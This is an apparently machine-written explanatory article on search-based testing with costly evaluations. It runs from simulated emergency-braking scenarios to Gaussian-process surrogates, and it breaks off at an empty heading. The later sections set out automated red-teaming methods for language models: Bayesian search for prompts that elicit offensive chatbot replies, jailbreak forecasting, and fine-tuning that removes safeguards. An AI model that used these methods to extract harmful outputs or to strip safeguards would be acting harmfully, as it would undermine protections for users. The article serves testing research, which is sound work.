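# Searching for failure-inducing test inputs when each evaluation is expensive

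## Failures, scores and evaluation budgets

Search-based testing uses optimisation algorithms to find inputs on which a system fails. Engineers apply it to driving software, aircraft controllers, ordinary programs and, more recently, applications built on large language models. These systems have too many possible inputs to test them all, and serious failures are often rare. A search runs some tests, measures how close each one came to a failure, and uses those measurements to choose the next tests, whereas random testing picks inputs without using earlier results. How well a search works depends on what the engineers count as a failure, how they measure closeness, and how many tests they have the time and resources to run.

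### A braking system as the running example

Sorokin, Munaro and Safin (2023) describe a small but complete example of the problem in their paper on *OpenSBT*, an open-source framework for testing driving software. A car with automatic emergency braking drives along a straight road, and a pedestrian initially hidden from the car starts to cross in front of it. Three numbers define the scenario: the car's speed (1 to 22 m/s), the pedestrian's speed (0.5 to 3 m/s), and the distance between them when the pedestrian starts walking (0 to 60 m). A simulator then runs the scenario.

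The *system under test* is the model, agent or vehicle software whose failures the engineers seek, in this case the braking software. One choice of the three numbers, say 15 m/s, 1.4 m/s and 30 m, is a *test input*. After each drive the framework computes two *scores*, which measure how close the test came to a failure. They are the smallest distance between car and pedestrian, and the car's speed at that moment. (Evolutionary computation calls a score "fitness".) The engineers look for inputs that make the distance small and the speed high. The *oracle* is the rule that decides whether a test counts as a failure. Here, a test counts as a failure if the distance is zero while the car is still moving. The *evaluation budget* is the number of tests allowed in the search, or the time or money available for them.

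Testing problems for language models have the same parts. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing language-model applications, defines a testing problem as four things: the application, a set $D$ of possible inputs, a function $F: D \to \mathbb{R}^m$ that gives each input $m$ scores, and an oracle $O: \mathbb{R}^m \to \{0,1\}$ that turns the scores into a verdict. One of the applications is an in-car assistant that recommends places to go. For example, a user asks for an Italian restaurant rated at least 4, the assistant suggests a Chinese one, and a second language model acting as judge gives the answer a low score.

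Score and oracle need separate definitions because the best score within reach may still not be a failure. If the brakes work well, the car might stop ten centimetres short of the pedestrian even in the worst drive in the range. Engineers decide what counts as a failure. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues, 2023) counts a drive as a failure only if the car hits the pedestrian at high speed. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020), which tests a system that warns drivers of pedestrians, also classes near misses as critical, meaning a gap of 1 m or less, or 0.5 seconds or less to impact. A car that rolls into someone at walking pace fails the OpenSBT oracle but passes the one that Nejati and colleagues used, so failure counts from different studies are hard to compare. The simulator also affects the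 results. When Borg and colleagues ran the same scenarios in two commercial simulators, they found different safety violations.

### Three tasks

"Finding failures" can mean three tasks, which Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) define formally in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. They write $x$ for the conditions the tester controls, $f(x)$ for the sequence of events that follows, and $\psi$ for the safety property, here "the car does not hit the pedestrian".

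Falsification means finding any failure at all:

$$x \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x) \notin \psi.$$

One collision is enough, however odd the conditions that produced it. A pedestrian who sprints out four metres ahead of the car would do.

Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failure that the road is most apt to produce:

$$\arg\max_x \; p(x) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x) \notin \psi.$$

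Finding the most likely failure requires a model $p(x)$ of how often each combination of conditions occurs, which engineers build from expert knowledge or recorded data. The survey treats the task as an ordinary search that minimises a score. The score is the distance from failure for a passing test and $-p(x)$ for a failing one, so the search first looks for a failure and then moves towards more common failures.

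Failure probability estimation asks how often the system will fail in use:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(x) \notin \psi\}\right].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the average runs over conditions drawn from $p(x)$. A falsification search picks inputs because they look dangerous, so the share of its tests that fail does not estimate $P_{\text{fail}}$. The tester can correct for this if they know how the tests were distributed. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes a correction for existing tests that sorts them into classes and weights each class's failure rate by how often the class occurs in reality. In a made-up example, 100 fast drives produce 20 failures and 100 slow drives produce one, for a raw failure rate of 10.5%. If only 5% of real encounters are fast, the estimate becomes $0.05 \times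 0.20 + 0.95 \times 0.01$, or about 2%. Importance sampling applies the same correction to each test individually. It draws inputs from a distribution $q(x)$ under which failures are common, and multiplies each observed failure by $p(x)/q(x)$.

The tasks can share one set of tests. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) present a single method for all three in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*. The method uses a surrogate model, a fast statistical model that predicts the results of tests not yet run.

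### How many random tests a rare failure takes

Suppose that each random test fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. One test passes with probability $1-p$, and $n$ tests all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

*Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023) calls this quantity the P-measure. The F-measure is the expected number of tests to reach the first failure. For random testing, it equals $1/p$ (*A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing*, 2019).

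The table applies the formula to $p = 0.001$, or one failure in a thousand tests. It also shows how long the tests would take at two average durations that Nejati and colleagues report, 1.2 minutes for a simulated emergency-braking drive and 84 minutes for a simulation of one day of a satellite's operation.

| Random tests | Chance of at least one failure | Time at 1.2 minutes each | Time at 84 minutes each |
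|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 2 hours | 6 days |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 20 hours | 58 days |
| 3,000 | 95.0% | 60 hours | 175 days |

A thousand tests is the average wait for a first failure, and yet 37% of test campaigns of that length end without one. A 99% chance takes about 4,600 tests. Each tenfold drop in $p$ multiplies all these numbers by roughly ten. (How small $p$ must be after a long run of passes is a separate calculation, which calls for a confidence bound.)

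The gap between testing and use is even wider for language models. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A behaviour that occurs once in a million queries has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in an evaluation of 1,000 random queries, but would appear about a thousand times in a billion queries.

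The formula also shows how a search can reduce the number of tests needed. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a book on concurrent software, calculates that raising a test's failure rate from 1% to 30% cuts the number of runs needed for 99% confidence from 458 to 13. In the braking example, suppose that all failures lie in one hundredth of the input space and that $p$ is 0.001 overall. Random tests confined to that hundredth would fail one time in ten, so 44 of them would give the same 99% chance of finding a failure as 4,600 tests across the whole space.

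Nobody knows beforehand where that hundredth lies. In the OpenSBT demonstration, a decision tree that the framework fitted to the results identified car speeds below 8.33 m/s (30 km/h) as a critical region. The warning system that Borg and colleagues tested was likely to break its safety requirement when the car went faster than 72 km/h, and this was the only such pattern that held in both simulators. An engineer who used the critical speeds from one system to choose tests for the other would have tested the wrong speeds.

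### What makes a test expensive

A simulated drive is slow partly because many driving simulators have to run in real time. Covering the inputs with a grid soon becomes impractical, even for simple scenes. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for another pedestrian-braking system, lists four walking speeds, seven crossing angles and ten distances for a pedestrian who crosses from the left, which makes 280 scenarios. Ten values for each of the three numbers in the running example would make 1,000 drives, or 20 hours at 1.2 minutes each. The system that Borg and colleagues tested has five inputs, and ten values for each would make 100,000 drives, or 83 days. The grid would still miss any failure between two of its points. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) suggests either running many simulations in parallel, which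 shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the amount of computation, or running fewer and choosing them better.

Even when each test takes only seconds, running every possible test can take weeks or years. In *STELLAR*, Sorokin and colleagues illustrate this with a malicious prompt described by eight features, such as its topic, style of persuasion and share of misspelt words. If each feature can take five values, there are $5^8$, or 390,625, combinations. At 5 seconds to generate and run each test, the full set takes more than 20 days. In the actual experiments, after the framework's choice of features, the safety study had 5,600 combinations, which would take under eight hours at the same speed. The navigation studies had 11.7 million, which would take almost two years. Each combination also covers many possible wordings, so even testing every combination would cover only a sample of the prompts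 that people might type.

Other tests require fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on new data. To find out whether some fine-tuning would remove a model's safeguards, a tester varies the *training configuration*: the data, the learning rate, the number of steps and the other choices that define a run. For each test, the tester trains a fresh copy of the original model, gives it a set of prompts and judges its answers. If a run takes one hour on one machine, 100 tests take about four days and 3,000 take 125 days. A benchmark such as TamperBench, which measures how well safeguards survive fine-tuning, has to work within such limits.

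The budgets in published studies are correspondingly modest. Borg and colleagues allowed each search 150 minutes, a limit that an earlier research team had agreed with the system's supplier. In the braking study that Nejati and colleagues re-examined, searches ran for 24 hours, enough for about 1,000 drives, and *STELLAR* also allowed 1,000 tests per run. A whole study needs more tests than these limits suggest, because search involves chance and a fair comparison of two algorithms repeats each of them several times. Nejati and colleagues ran theirs ten times. Unreliable test equipment can require further repetition. One of the simulators in the study by Borg and colleagues lost about a fifth of its messages on the way to the system under test, so the team ran every scenario there 20 times to compensate.

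A search budget set in hours measures what an engineer has to spend, but results are hard to reproduce because they depend on the hardware. A budget set in number of tests is easy to reproduce but leaves out the time the search algorithm takes between tests.

### Pass/fail results and graded scores

If a car misses the pedestrian by 9 m, 3 m and 0.4 m in three drives, an oracle returns the same verdict, no failure, for each. With only that verdict, a search can only guess which drive to start from until it finds its first failure. The smallest distance between car and pedestrian ranks the drives, so the search can try small changes to the 0.4 m drive. Corso and colleagues require such a score, which they call a cost function, to stay at or above some threshold $\epsilon$ exactly when the system is safe. Any input that pushes the score below $\epsilon$ is then a failure, and values just above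 $\epsilon$ mark near misses.

Fuzzing tests programs with large numbers of slightly altered inputs. Many fuzzers keep an altered input only if it makes the program take a branch that no earlier input reached. Suppose a faulty piece of code runs only when the input equals 4,000. The inputs 10 and 3,990 both miss it, so such a fuzzer discards both. A score that measures distance from 4,000 would show that 3,990 is closer and should be altered next. *Learning How to Search* (2021) describes scores of this kind for automatic test generation. *Fuzzing with Quantitative and Adaptive Hot-Bytes Identification* (2023) gives an example in which five altered inputs all fail to reach either of two remaining branches. The fuzzers AFL and Angora discard all five and start again from the original input. The paper's method measures each input's distance to both branches, keeps the two inputs that offer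 the best compromises between them, and drops the original.

The same reasoning helps with language models. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* considers 100 jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) that all fail, so a count of successes would be zero. The paper instead uses the probability that each prompt elicits the unwanted behaviour. It tracks how the highest of these probabilities grow with the number of prompts, and uses that growth to forecast whether any of 100,000 similar prompts would succeed. The authors warn that the forecasts are sensitive to the choice of evaluation set.

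A graded score helps only if it falls as real danger grows, and it is easy to choose one that doesn't. For example, the distance between a car and a pedestrian reaches zero when the car hits the pedestrian, but also when the pedestrian walks into the side of the car. Nejati and colleagues measured the distance from the front of the car instead, so that their search would favour collisions in which the front hits the pedestrian.

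A score that combines several quantities can hide changes in one of them. Corso and colleagues give the example of a rule that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. A standard score for such rules, called robustness, takes the larger of the two safety margins at each moment and then the smallest of these values over the flight. When the aircraft are 3,000 feet apart horizontally, the horizontal margin is 2,500 feet. The score at that moment is 2,500 whether they are 900 or 90 feet apart vertically, so it can't guide a search toward flights where they approach the same altitude. Rescaling the quantities helps if the tester knows their ranges. If the score is flat everywhere except at one narrow spot, a search can learn nothing from past tests, and random testing does as well as any search.

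### The evolutionary loop

Evolutionary algorithms are a common way to put graded scores to use. They keep a *population*, a set of candidate inputs from which they breed new ones. With the details of individual methods left out, the loop has six steps:

1. Sample. Draw an initial population of $k$ inputs at random. Some studies use Latin hypercube sampling, which cuts each range into equal slices and takes one value from every slice, so that no large stretch goes untested.
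2. Evaluate. Run each input on the system under test and record its scores. For slow simulators, nearly all of the budget goes here.
3. Select. Take two candidates at random, keep the one with the better scores as a parent, and repeat until there are enough parents.
4. Recombine. Exchange values between two parents. From (18 m/s, 1.2 m/s, 25 m) and (9 m/s, 2.5 m/s, 32 m), a swap of the pedestrian speeds makes (18 m/s, 2.5 m/s, 25 m) and (9 m/s, 1.2 m/s, 32 m).
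5. Mutate. With some probability, shift a value by a small random amount and cut it off at the end of its range.
6. Repeat. Evaluate the children, keep the $k$ best candidates as the new population, and return to step 3 until the budget runs out.

*STELLAR* stores every test it evaluates and applies the oracle to all of them at the end. Its population is 20, so a budget of 1,000 tests allows about 50 rounds. Borg and colleagues used a population of 10.

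When there is more than one score, "best" has to be defined. A drive that misses by 0.5 m at 3 m/s comes closer than one that misses by 2 m at 12 m/s, but it is also slower, so neither is worse on both scores. NSGA-II, the algorithm used in both of those studies and in one of the OpenSBT demonstrations, ranks candidates by dominance. One input dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Among candidates of equal rank, NSGA-II first selects those whose scores have few close neighbours.

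If high car speed and a short starting distance each make a drive more dangerous, recombination can combine them in one step. Small mutations work better when a collision depends on the pedestrian reaching the lane just as the car arrives, because swapping in a single value from another test will often spoil the timing.

Within the same budget the loop usually beats blind testing. In the earlier study that Borg and colleagues built on, NSGA-II outperformed random search within a 150-minute budget. Sorokin and colleagues report that *STELLAR* exposed on average 2.5 times as many failures as the baselines, and at most 4.3 times as many. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, a later paper from the same group (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), reports, however, that the original search concentrated on the regions with the most failures, so the many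 failures it found belonged to a narrow set of failure modes, which are groups of failures that share a cause or a pattern of behaviour.

The loop also wastes simulation results. A drive that scores badly drops out of the population, and its result no longer influences which inputs come next, even though the simulation took 1.2 minutes and showed that this part of the input space is safe.

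## Using past results to choose the next test

Bayesian optimisation uses every past result, including the unremarkable ones, to choose each new test. It fits a surrogate model to the scores collected so far, and the model attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. A formula called the *acquisition rule* uses the predictions and uncertainties to choose the next input. The system under test runs on that input, the new score is added to the data, and the loop repeats. In the braking example, a drive in which the car stops 9 m short lowers the predicted danger of similar drives, so the search can skip them.

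The calculations between tests take time, so the method is worth using only when the tests themselves are slow. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, recommends it for functions that take minutes or hours to evaluate and have fewer than 20 continuous inputs. A simulated drive with three inputs fits that description well, but a language model prompt doesn't because it is text, so the applications to language models below depend on ways of turning text into numbers.

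From here on, a higher score means a test came closer to a failure. The distance between car and pedestrian gets smaller as a test approaches failure, so such a search would use the negative of that distance as the score.

### Predicting the scores of untested inputs

The usual surrogate is a *Gaussian process*, which treats the unknown scores at any set of inputs as draws from a joint normal distribution. Two functions describe it before the first test. The prior mean $\mu(x)$ is the score that the tester expects at input $x$. The kernel $k(x,x')$ is the covariance between the scores at two inputs, and it is large when the tester expects the two scores to be alike. A common choice, which *Efficient computation of the Knowledge Gradient for Bayesian Optimization* (2022) gives alongside an alternative called the Matérn kernel, is the squared exponential:

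$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{(x_i-x_i')^2}{\ell_i^2}\right).$$

Here $s^2$ is the variance of the scores before any test, and $\ell_i$ is the length scale of input $i$, roughly the distance over which scores stay similar. Suppose the length scales are 5 m/s for the car's speed, 0.5 m/s for the pedestrian's speed and 10 m for the starting distance, and $s^2=1$. The drives (15 m/s, 1.4 m/s, 30 m) and (16 m/s, 1.4 m/s, 35 m) then have a covariance of 0.87, so the result of one helps predict the result of the other. If the second drive is instead (5 m/s, 1.4 m/s, 30 m), the covariance is 0.14. The software usually sets the length scales to the values that make the observed scores most probable.

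After $t$ tests at inputs $X$ with scores $y$, the prediction for a new input $x$ is again a normal distribution. Its mean and variance are

$$\mu_t(x) = \mu(x) + k(x,X)\,K^{-1}\,(y-\mu(X)),$$

$$\sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - k(x,X)\,K^{-1}\,k(X,x).$$

The matrix $K$ holds the covariances between all pairs of tested inputs, with the noise variance added on the diagonal if the same test can give different scores. The first formula starts from the prior mean and adds a weighted sum of the gaps between observed and expected scores. Tests near $x$ usually get the most weight. The second formula starts from the prior variance and subtracts the reduction due to the tests. It does not contain $y$, so with a fixed kernel the uncertainty depends on which inputs were tested but not on their scores.

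A small example has one input, a length scale of 1, a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 1 and no noise. Two tests scored 0.2 at $x=0$ and 0.8 at $x=2$. The covariance between them is $e^{-2}$, or about 0.135. At $x=2.5$, close to the better result, the formulas give a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.46. At $x=5$, three length scales from the nearest test, the mean is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 1.00, which is almost exactly the prior. The next test could be at $x=2.5$, where the predicted score is higher, or at $x=5$, where the score is more uncertain.

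### Three acquisition rules

*Expected improvement* asks by how much the next test would beat the best score so far, on average, if a test that fails to beat it counts as zero:

$$\mathrm{EI}(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max(f(x)-f^+,0)\right]=(\mu_t-f^+)\,\Phi(z)+\sigma_t\,\varphi(z), \qquad z=\frac{\mu_t-f^+}{\sigma_t}.$$

Here $f^+$ is the best score, which is 0.8 in the example, and $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. The *upper confidence bound* is simpler and ranks inputs by $\mu_t(x)+\beta\sigma_t(x)$. The tester sets $\beta$ according to how much uncertainty should raise an input's rank.

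Both rules look for the highest score. A tester who wants to know the whole range of conditions in which a system fails has a different aim, and can use the same sum to mark out a *failure region*. If a score of at least $\lambda$ counts as a failure, the probable failure region is

$$\{x : \mu_t(x)+\beta\sigma_t(x)\ge\lambda\}.$$

A second rule then picks an input inside the region, for example the one with the largest variance. An input well above the threshold has no advantage over one that barely reaches it.

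| | $x=2.5$ | $x=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted mean | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Standard deviation | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Expected improvement over 0.8 | 0.139 | 0.122 |
| Mean + 1 standard deviation | 1.16 | 1.01 |
| Mean + 2 standard deviations | 1.63 | 2.01 |
| Chance of a score of at least 0.5 | 67% | 31% |

Expected improvement is slightly higher at 2.5 than at 5. The upper confidence bound picks 2.5 with $\beta=1$ and 5 with $\beta=2$, switching at about $\beta=1.29$. (If every point on the line were available, $\beta=1$ would pick one near $x=3$.) With a failure threshold of 0.5 and $\beta=0$, the region rule's region contains only inputs with at least an even chance of failing, so 2.5 is the only candidate. With $\beta=1$ the region contains both inputs, and the rule picks 5 because its variance is larger, whereas the upper confidence bound picks 2.5 at the same $\beta$.

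Suppose the search tests $x=2.5$ and gets a score of 0.9. The update raises the predicted mean at $x=3$ from 0.48 to 0.80 and cuts the standard deviation there from 0.79 to 0.29. At $x=5$, which is farther from the tested input, the mean and standard deviation barely change.

These rules don't guarantee varied failures. Once a search for the highest score has found a cluster of failures, nearby inputs have high predicted means, and the search can spend a long time collecting near-copies of the failures it has already found.

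### Bayesian red teaming

*Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) is an early application of Bayesian optimization to testing language models. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before other people do. The researchers tested chatbots, a text-completion model and an image generator, looking mainly for offensive replies. A classifier scored each exchange from −1 to 1, and anything above 0 counted as a failure.

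A Gaussian process takes numbers as input, so a pre-trained language model converted each message into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that is similar for messages of similar meaning. The set of all possible messages is far too large to search, so Lee and colleagues prepared pools of candidates. For the chatbots, these pools held between 63,000 and a million messages, taken from dialogue datasets or written by other language models. The search began with a random sample from the pool and then used expected improvement to choose the remaining tests. It was limited to 20,000 queries for BlenderBot-3B, an open chatbot, and 5,000 for two chatbots built on GPT-3.5.

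Budgets of that size make the method slow, because the time to invert $K$ grows with the cube of the number of tests. The team fitted the surrogate to at most 1,000 past results, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. It also sent tests in batches of ten, chosen from the 200 best candidates in a way that favoured dissimilar messages.

To keep the failures varied, the search maximised a difference:

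$$f(u)-\lambda\cdot\text{Self-BLEU}(\{u\}\cup T^+).$$

Here $f(u)$ is the classifier's score for message $u$, $T^+$ is the set of failures found so far, and Self-BLEU measures how much their wording overlaps. $\lambda$ is now a weight, not the failure threshold. The program can compute the overlap exactly, so only $f$ needs a surrogate. The weight rises when the overlap exceeds a set limit and falls when the overlap drops well below it. The search also encourages variety by capping $f^+$, the best result so far, at 0 when it calculates expected improvement. Without that cap, one extremely offensive reply would raise $f^+$ so high that ordinary failures could hardly improve on it.

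One version of the method only selects messages from the pool. Another also edits them by replacing words, and uses two Gaussian processes. One Gaussian process predicts the highest score a message could reach after editing, and the other predicts the score of each edited message. The table gives the share of queries to BlenderBot-3B that produced an offensive reply, for three of the pools.

| Method | Machine-written pool (Bloom) | ConvAI2 dialogues | Adversarial dialogues (BAD) |
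|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.8% | 1.1% | 25.2% |
| Surrogate selects | 10.3% | 4.3% | 50.2% |
| Most offensive messages first | 7.8% | 4.8% | 57.2% |
| Surrogate selects, knowing how offensive each message is | 12.4% | 4.8% | 57.5% |
| Language model fine-tuned on known failures | 12.0% | 16.4% | 52.6% |
| Surrogate selects and edits | 39.1% | 44.0% | 65.2% |

On the machine-written pool, random choice would find about 160 failures in 20,000 queries, selection about 2,060, and selection with editing about 7,820. The wording of the failures was slightly more varied than under random choice. The fine-tuned model had the advantage of learning from the chatbot's replies to the entire pool, which required up to a million extra queries not shown in the table.

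Sorting messages by how offensive they are, the method in the third row, requires no surrogate, and on two of the three pools it did about as well as the surrogate that had the same information. But on a collection of prompts for GPT-3, it found toxic continuations in 24.0% of cases, compared with 34.1% for random choice and 59.1% for the surrogate with the same information. The largest gains over every baseline came with editing. The main comparison has no baseline that edits words at random, so it doesn't show how much of those gains came from the surrogate rather than from editing alone.

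A search that maximises a classifier's score will collect the classifier's mistakes along with real failures. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier can mistake harmless replies for offensive ones, and they suggest using a higher threshold or human raters.

### Starting from other models' results

Each campaign of Bayesian red teaming uses its first queries on random messages, even if other testers have already tried the same messages on a dozen other chatbots. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) starts from such earlier results instead. The framework, from Google DeepMind, estimates how often a model fails on a benchmark and finds individual failures. The experiments cover 16 models and nine benchmarks, including school maths, yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning, law exams and judgements about toxic text. A wrong answer scores 1 and a right one 0.

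When earlier models have answered the same questions, the framework takes its prior directly from their results. If $y_i$ lists model $i$'s scores on all the questions and there are $N$ earlier models, then

$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_i y_i, \qquad \hat\Sigma=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_i (y_i-\hat\mu)(y_i-\hat\mu)^{\mathsf T}.$$

The prior mean for a question is the share of earlier models that got it wrong. The covariance of two questions is positive if the same models tended to fail both. Neither depends on the text of the questions. Suppose that models A and B failed questions 1 and 2 and passed question 3, while model C did the opposite. If a new model fails question 1 and there is no noise, the posterior formula raises the predicted score of question 2 from 2/3 to 1 and lowers that of question 3 from 1/3 to 0.

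When no earlier results exist for the questions, the framework uses embeddings, as Bayesian red teaming does. It can use them raw or pass them through a small network trained on results from other benchmarks.

ProEval needed 8 to 65 times fewer samples than its competitors to estimate a model's true failure rate to within one percentage point. It treats the failure rate as an average of surrogate predictions, a technique called Bayesian quadrature. The competitors were random sampling and two methods that use a random forest, a standard machine-learning model, to choose questions and then reweight the answers. The figure comes from testing one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on four benchmarks. It counts samples until the error falls to one percentage point, but a tester who does not know the true rate cannot tell when that happens.

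### Choosing a topic first

To find failures, ProEval uses the region rule. Among the inputs in the probable failure region, it prefers the one with the largest variance:

$$\alpha(x)=\mathbb{1}\{\mu_t(x)+\beta\sigma_t(x)\ge\lambda\}\cdot\sigma_t^2(x).$$

Huang and colleagues use this rule in three ways. The simplest picks questions from an existing pool. The second takes the highest-ranked questions as examples and prompts a language model to write a new, harder question with the same pattern of reasoning. But the model tends to copy the subject as well, so examples about counting apples lead to more questions about counting apples.

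The third method separates subject from pattern. Before the search starts, a program sorts the pool into topics. For each new test the search first chooses a topic, then gives the writer examples from anywhere in the pool and asks it to carry their pattern over into that topic. It chooses topics with a formula called UCB1, a relative of the upper confidence bound:

$$\bar r_s+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_s}}.$$

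Here $\bar r_s$ is the share of tests on topic $s$ that failed, $n_s$ is the number of tests on that topic, and $n$ is the total number of tests. Suppose 8 of 20 tests on shopping failed and 1 of 4 tests on travel failed. Shopping scores 0.96 and travel scores 1.51, so the next test is about travel, even though travel has had a lower failure rate so far.

Each method had 100 tests per run, and the results are averages over ten runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the system under test, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the questions. The table shows the share of tests that counted as failures when the surrogate used raw embeddings.

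| Source of the question | Yes/no reasoning | School maths |
|---|---|---|
| Pool, random choice | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| Pool, surrogate's choice | 48.0% | 30.0% |
| New question, no guidance | 30.3% | 7.3% |
| New question, random topic | 20.0% | 5.3% |
| New question, random examples | 22.3% | 6.3% |
| New question, surrogate's examples | 40.3% | 27.7% |
| New question, surrogate's examples, UCB1 topic | 26.0% | 31.3% |

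The best evidence for the surrogate is that failures nearly doubled on the reasoning questions and rose more than fourfold in maths when its examples replaced random ones. The writer's instructions were almost the same in both cases, although in maths only the instructions used with the surrogate's examples told it to mimic the examples' reasoning.

The benefit of topic-first sampling is less certain. On a diversity score between 0 and 1, it raised the score for the reasoning questions from 0.71 to 0.74 and left maths at 0.73. With raw embeddings, it found a third fewer failures on the reasoning questions but some more in maths. With trained embeddings, it did not change the failure rate on either set. The pool method found the most reasoning failures, but its diversity score was only 0.54.

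Huang and colleagues report that ProEval finds 2 to 5 times more failures than other ways of generating questions with a language model. That range comes from comparisons with unguided generation, in which the model writing the questions is given neither examples nor a topic. On GPT-5, the topic-first method with trained embeddings found failures in 18.9% of reasoning tests, compared with 5.1% for unguided generation, and in 16.8% of maths tests, compared with 3.2%. But on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the topic-first method with raw embeddings found fewer reasoning failures than unguided generation (26.0% against 30.3%). The experiments did not include Bayesian red teaming or other automated searches for failures, so they don't show whether ProEval beats those methods.

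Some failures may also have been mislabeled, because the writer supplied the reference answer to its own question and any different answer from the system under test counted as wrong. Four of the researchers checked 80 questions by hand and found that the writer had answered 90% of them correctly. In most of the other cases, the system under test had made the same mistake, so its wrong answer was not counted as a failure. They conclude that the reported failure rates are, if anything, too low.

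The sample failures in the paper make that conclusion hard to accept. Of the five maths questions it prints as failures found by the topic-first method, at least two have no possible answer. In one, a quiz player answers 15 questions and gets three times as many right as wrong, which would require 3.75 wrong answers. In another, the two conditions on a person's age contradict each other, since one gives 25.5 years and the other about 13.3. Huang and colleagues argue that the comparison between methods is still fair because every method used the same writer. But a writer told to imitate hard questions may produce more broken ones than a writer asked for an ordinary question, and the extra "failures" would count in ProEval's favour.

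### When the surrogate is wrong

Both applications assume that similar inputs have similar scores. The length scale sets how far that similarity extends, and a wrong value can cause the search to miss a failure. Suppose again that the prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that tests at $x=0$ and $x=1$ both score 0. With a length scale of 1, the surrogate gives the midpoint a 0.2% chance of scoring above 0.5, so the search is unlikely to test there. With a length scale of 0.2, the chance is 31%. Collisions that depend on exact timing occur only in a narrow range of inputs, so if the length scale is too long, the search could miss one that lies between two safe drives.

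For language models, similar messages get similar scores often enough to guide a search, but a safe result for one message is weak evidence about its close neighbours. The surrogate of Lee and colleagues raised the failure rate from 0.8% to 10.3% by selection alone, which it could not have done if scores were unrelated to the meaning of a message. But their editing results show that replacing a few words in a message often changes the reply from safe to offensive.

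Whether an embedding captures the right kind of similarity is a separate matter. Two maths problems about apples can differ greatly in difficulty, and a problem about apples can be hard for the same reason as one about trains. Huang and colleagues provide several relevant measurements, all from the task of estimating failure rates from 1% of a benchmark, which means 7 to 20 questions:

- For Gemini 2.5 Flash, raw embeddings gave a larger error than random sampling on seven of the nine benchmarks. For GPT-4o they gave a smaller error on eight of nine.
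- In a stricter test on Gemini 2.5 Flash, without earlier results from the benchmark in question, raw embeddings beat random sampling on six of nine.
- Adding the model's written reasoning to the embedding of the question reduced the error on six of seven benchmarks, though on one of them only just.

With so few questions, much of this variation may be due to chance. The gain from adding the reasoning suggests that the text of a question leaves out much of what makes it hard for a particular model. But the tester has to run the model on a question to obtain its reasoning, which saves only the work of judging the answer. The choice of embedding model also affects the error, which ranged from 4.3 percentage points with the best of four models to 9.0 with the worst in a preliminary comparison with 50 samples on the reasoning benchmark. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the size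 of the embeddings, but the errors of the two best models differed by more than two points even though both models produce 3,072 numbers per text.

The prior from earlier models avoids embeddings and makes a stronger assumption, that the new model fails where the old ones did. The formula for $\hat\Sigma$ shows how strong it is. If every earlier model answered a question correctly, its prior mean and variance are both zero, and the surrogate treats a correct answer from the new model as certain. No test of other questions can change that prediction. A weakness that appears for the first time in the new model is therefore invisible on those questions, and a tester looking for new kinds of failure would care about exactly those. (The experiments on finding failures used embeddings and escape this particular problem.)

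The assumption often holds. On the two benchmarks where Huang and colleagues checked this, every pair of models had positively correlated results, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash the prior from earlier models beat random sampling on all nine benchmarks. The prior did much worse for models unlike the rest. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, its error was larger than that of random sampling on four of seven benchmarks. For Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, its estimate on school maths was off by 29.8 percentage points, compared with 6.3 for random sampling.

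ProEval groups models that make similar mistakes, based on their question-by-question results on other benchmarks, and builds the prior for a new model only from earlier models in the same group. If the group has fewer than three earlier models, ProEval gives no estimate. This happened in 17 of 78 trials (22%), and the average error over the remaining trials was 2.7 percentage points. When it used the same grouping but always gave an estimate, the average error over all 78 trials was 3.9 points.

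Most of that improvement comes from leaving out the hard cases. A prior built from all the other models, without grouping or abstention, had an average error of 2.8 points over all 78 trials, about the same as the version with both had on the 61 easier trials it kept. Grouping did give a slightly lower median error, 1.1 points against 1.3. Abstention helps more by warning the tester than by improving the estimates.

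The warning also requires data that a tester may not have, because ProEval needs a model's results on other benchmarks to place it in a group. In the experiments that treated the system under test as new, no such results existed, so Huang and colleagues built the prior from every earlier model. That worked well for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which resembles the earlier models. For a model that might not resemble them, a tester would have to spend part of the budget on other questions to find out whether the old results apply.

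## Learning from cheaper tests and weaker systems

ProEval uses results from other models. A tester can also learn from earlier versions of the system under test, which usually fail more often than the finished one and so provide more examples of failure. Another option is to run the finished system itself in a simplified simulation that takes less compute.

### Failure predictors trained on earlier versions

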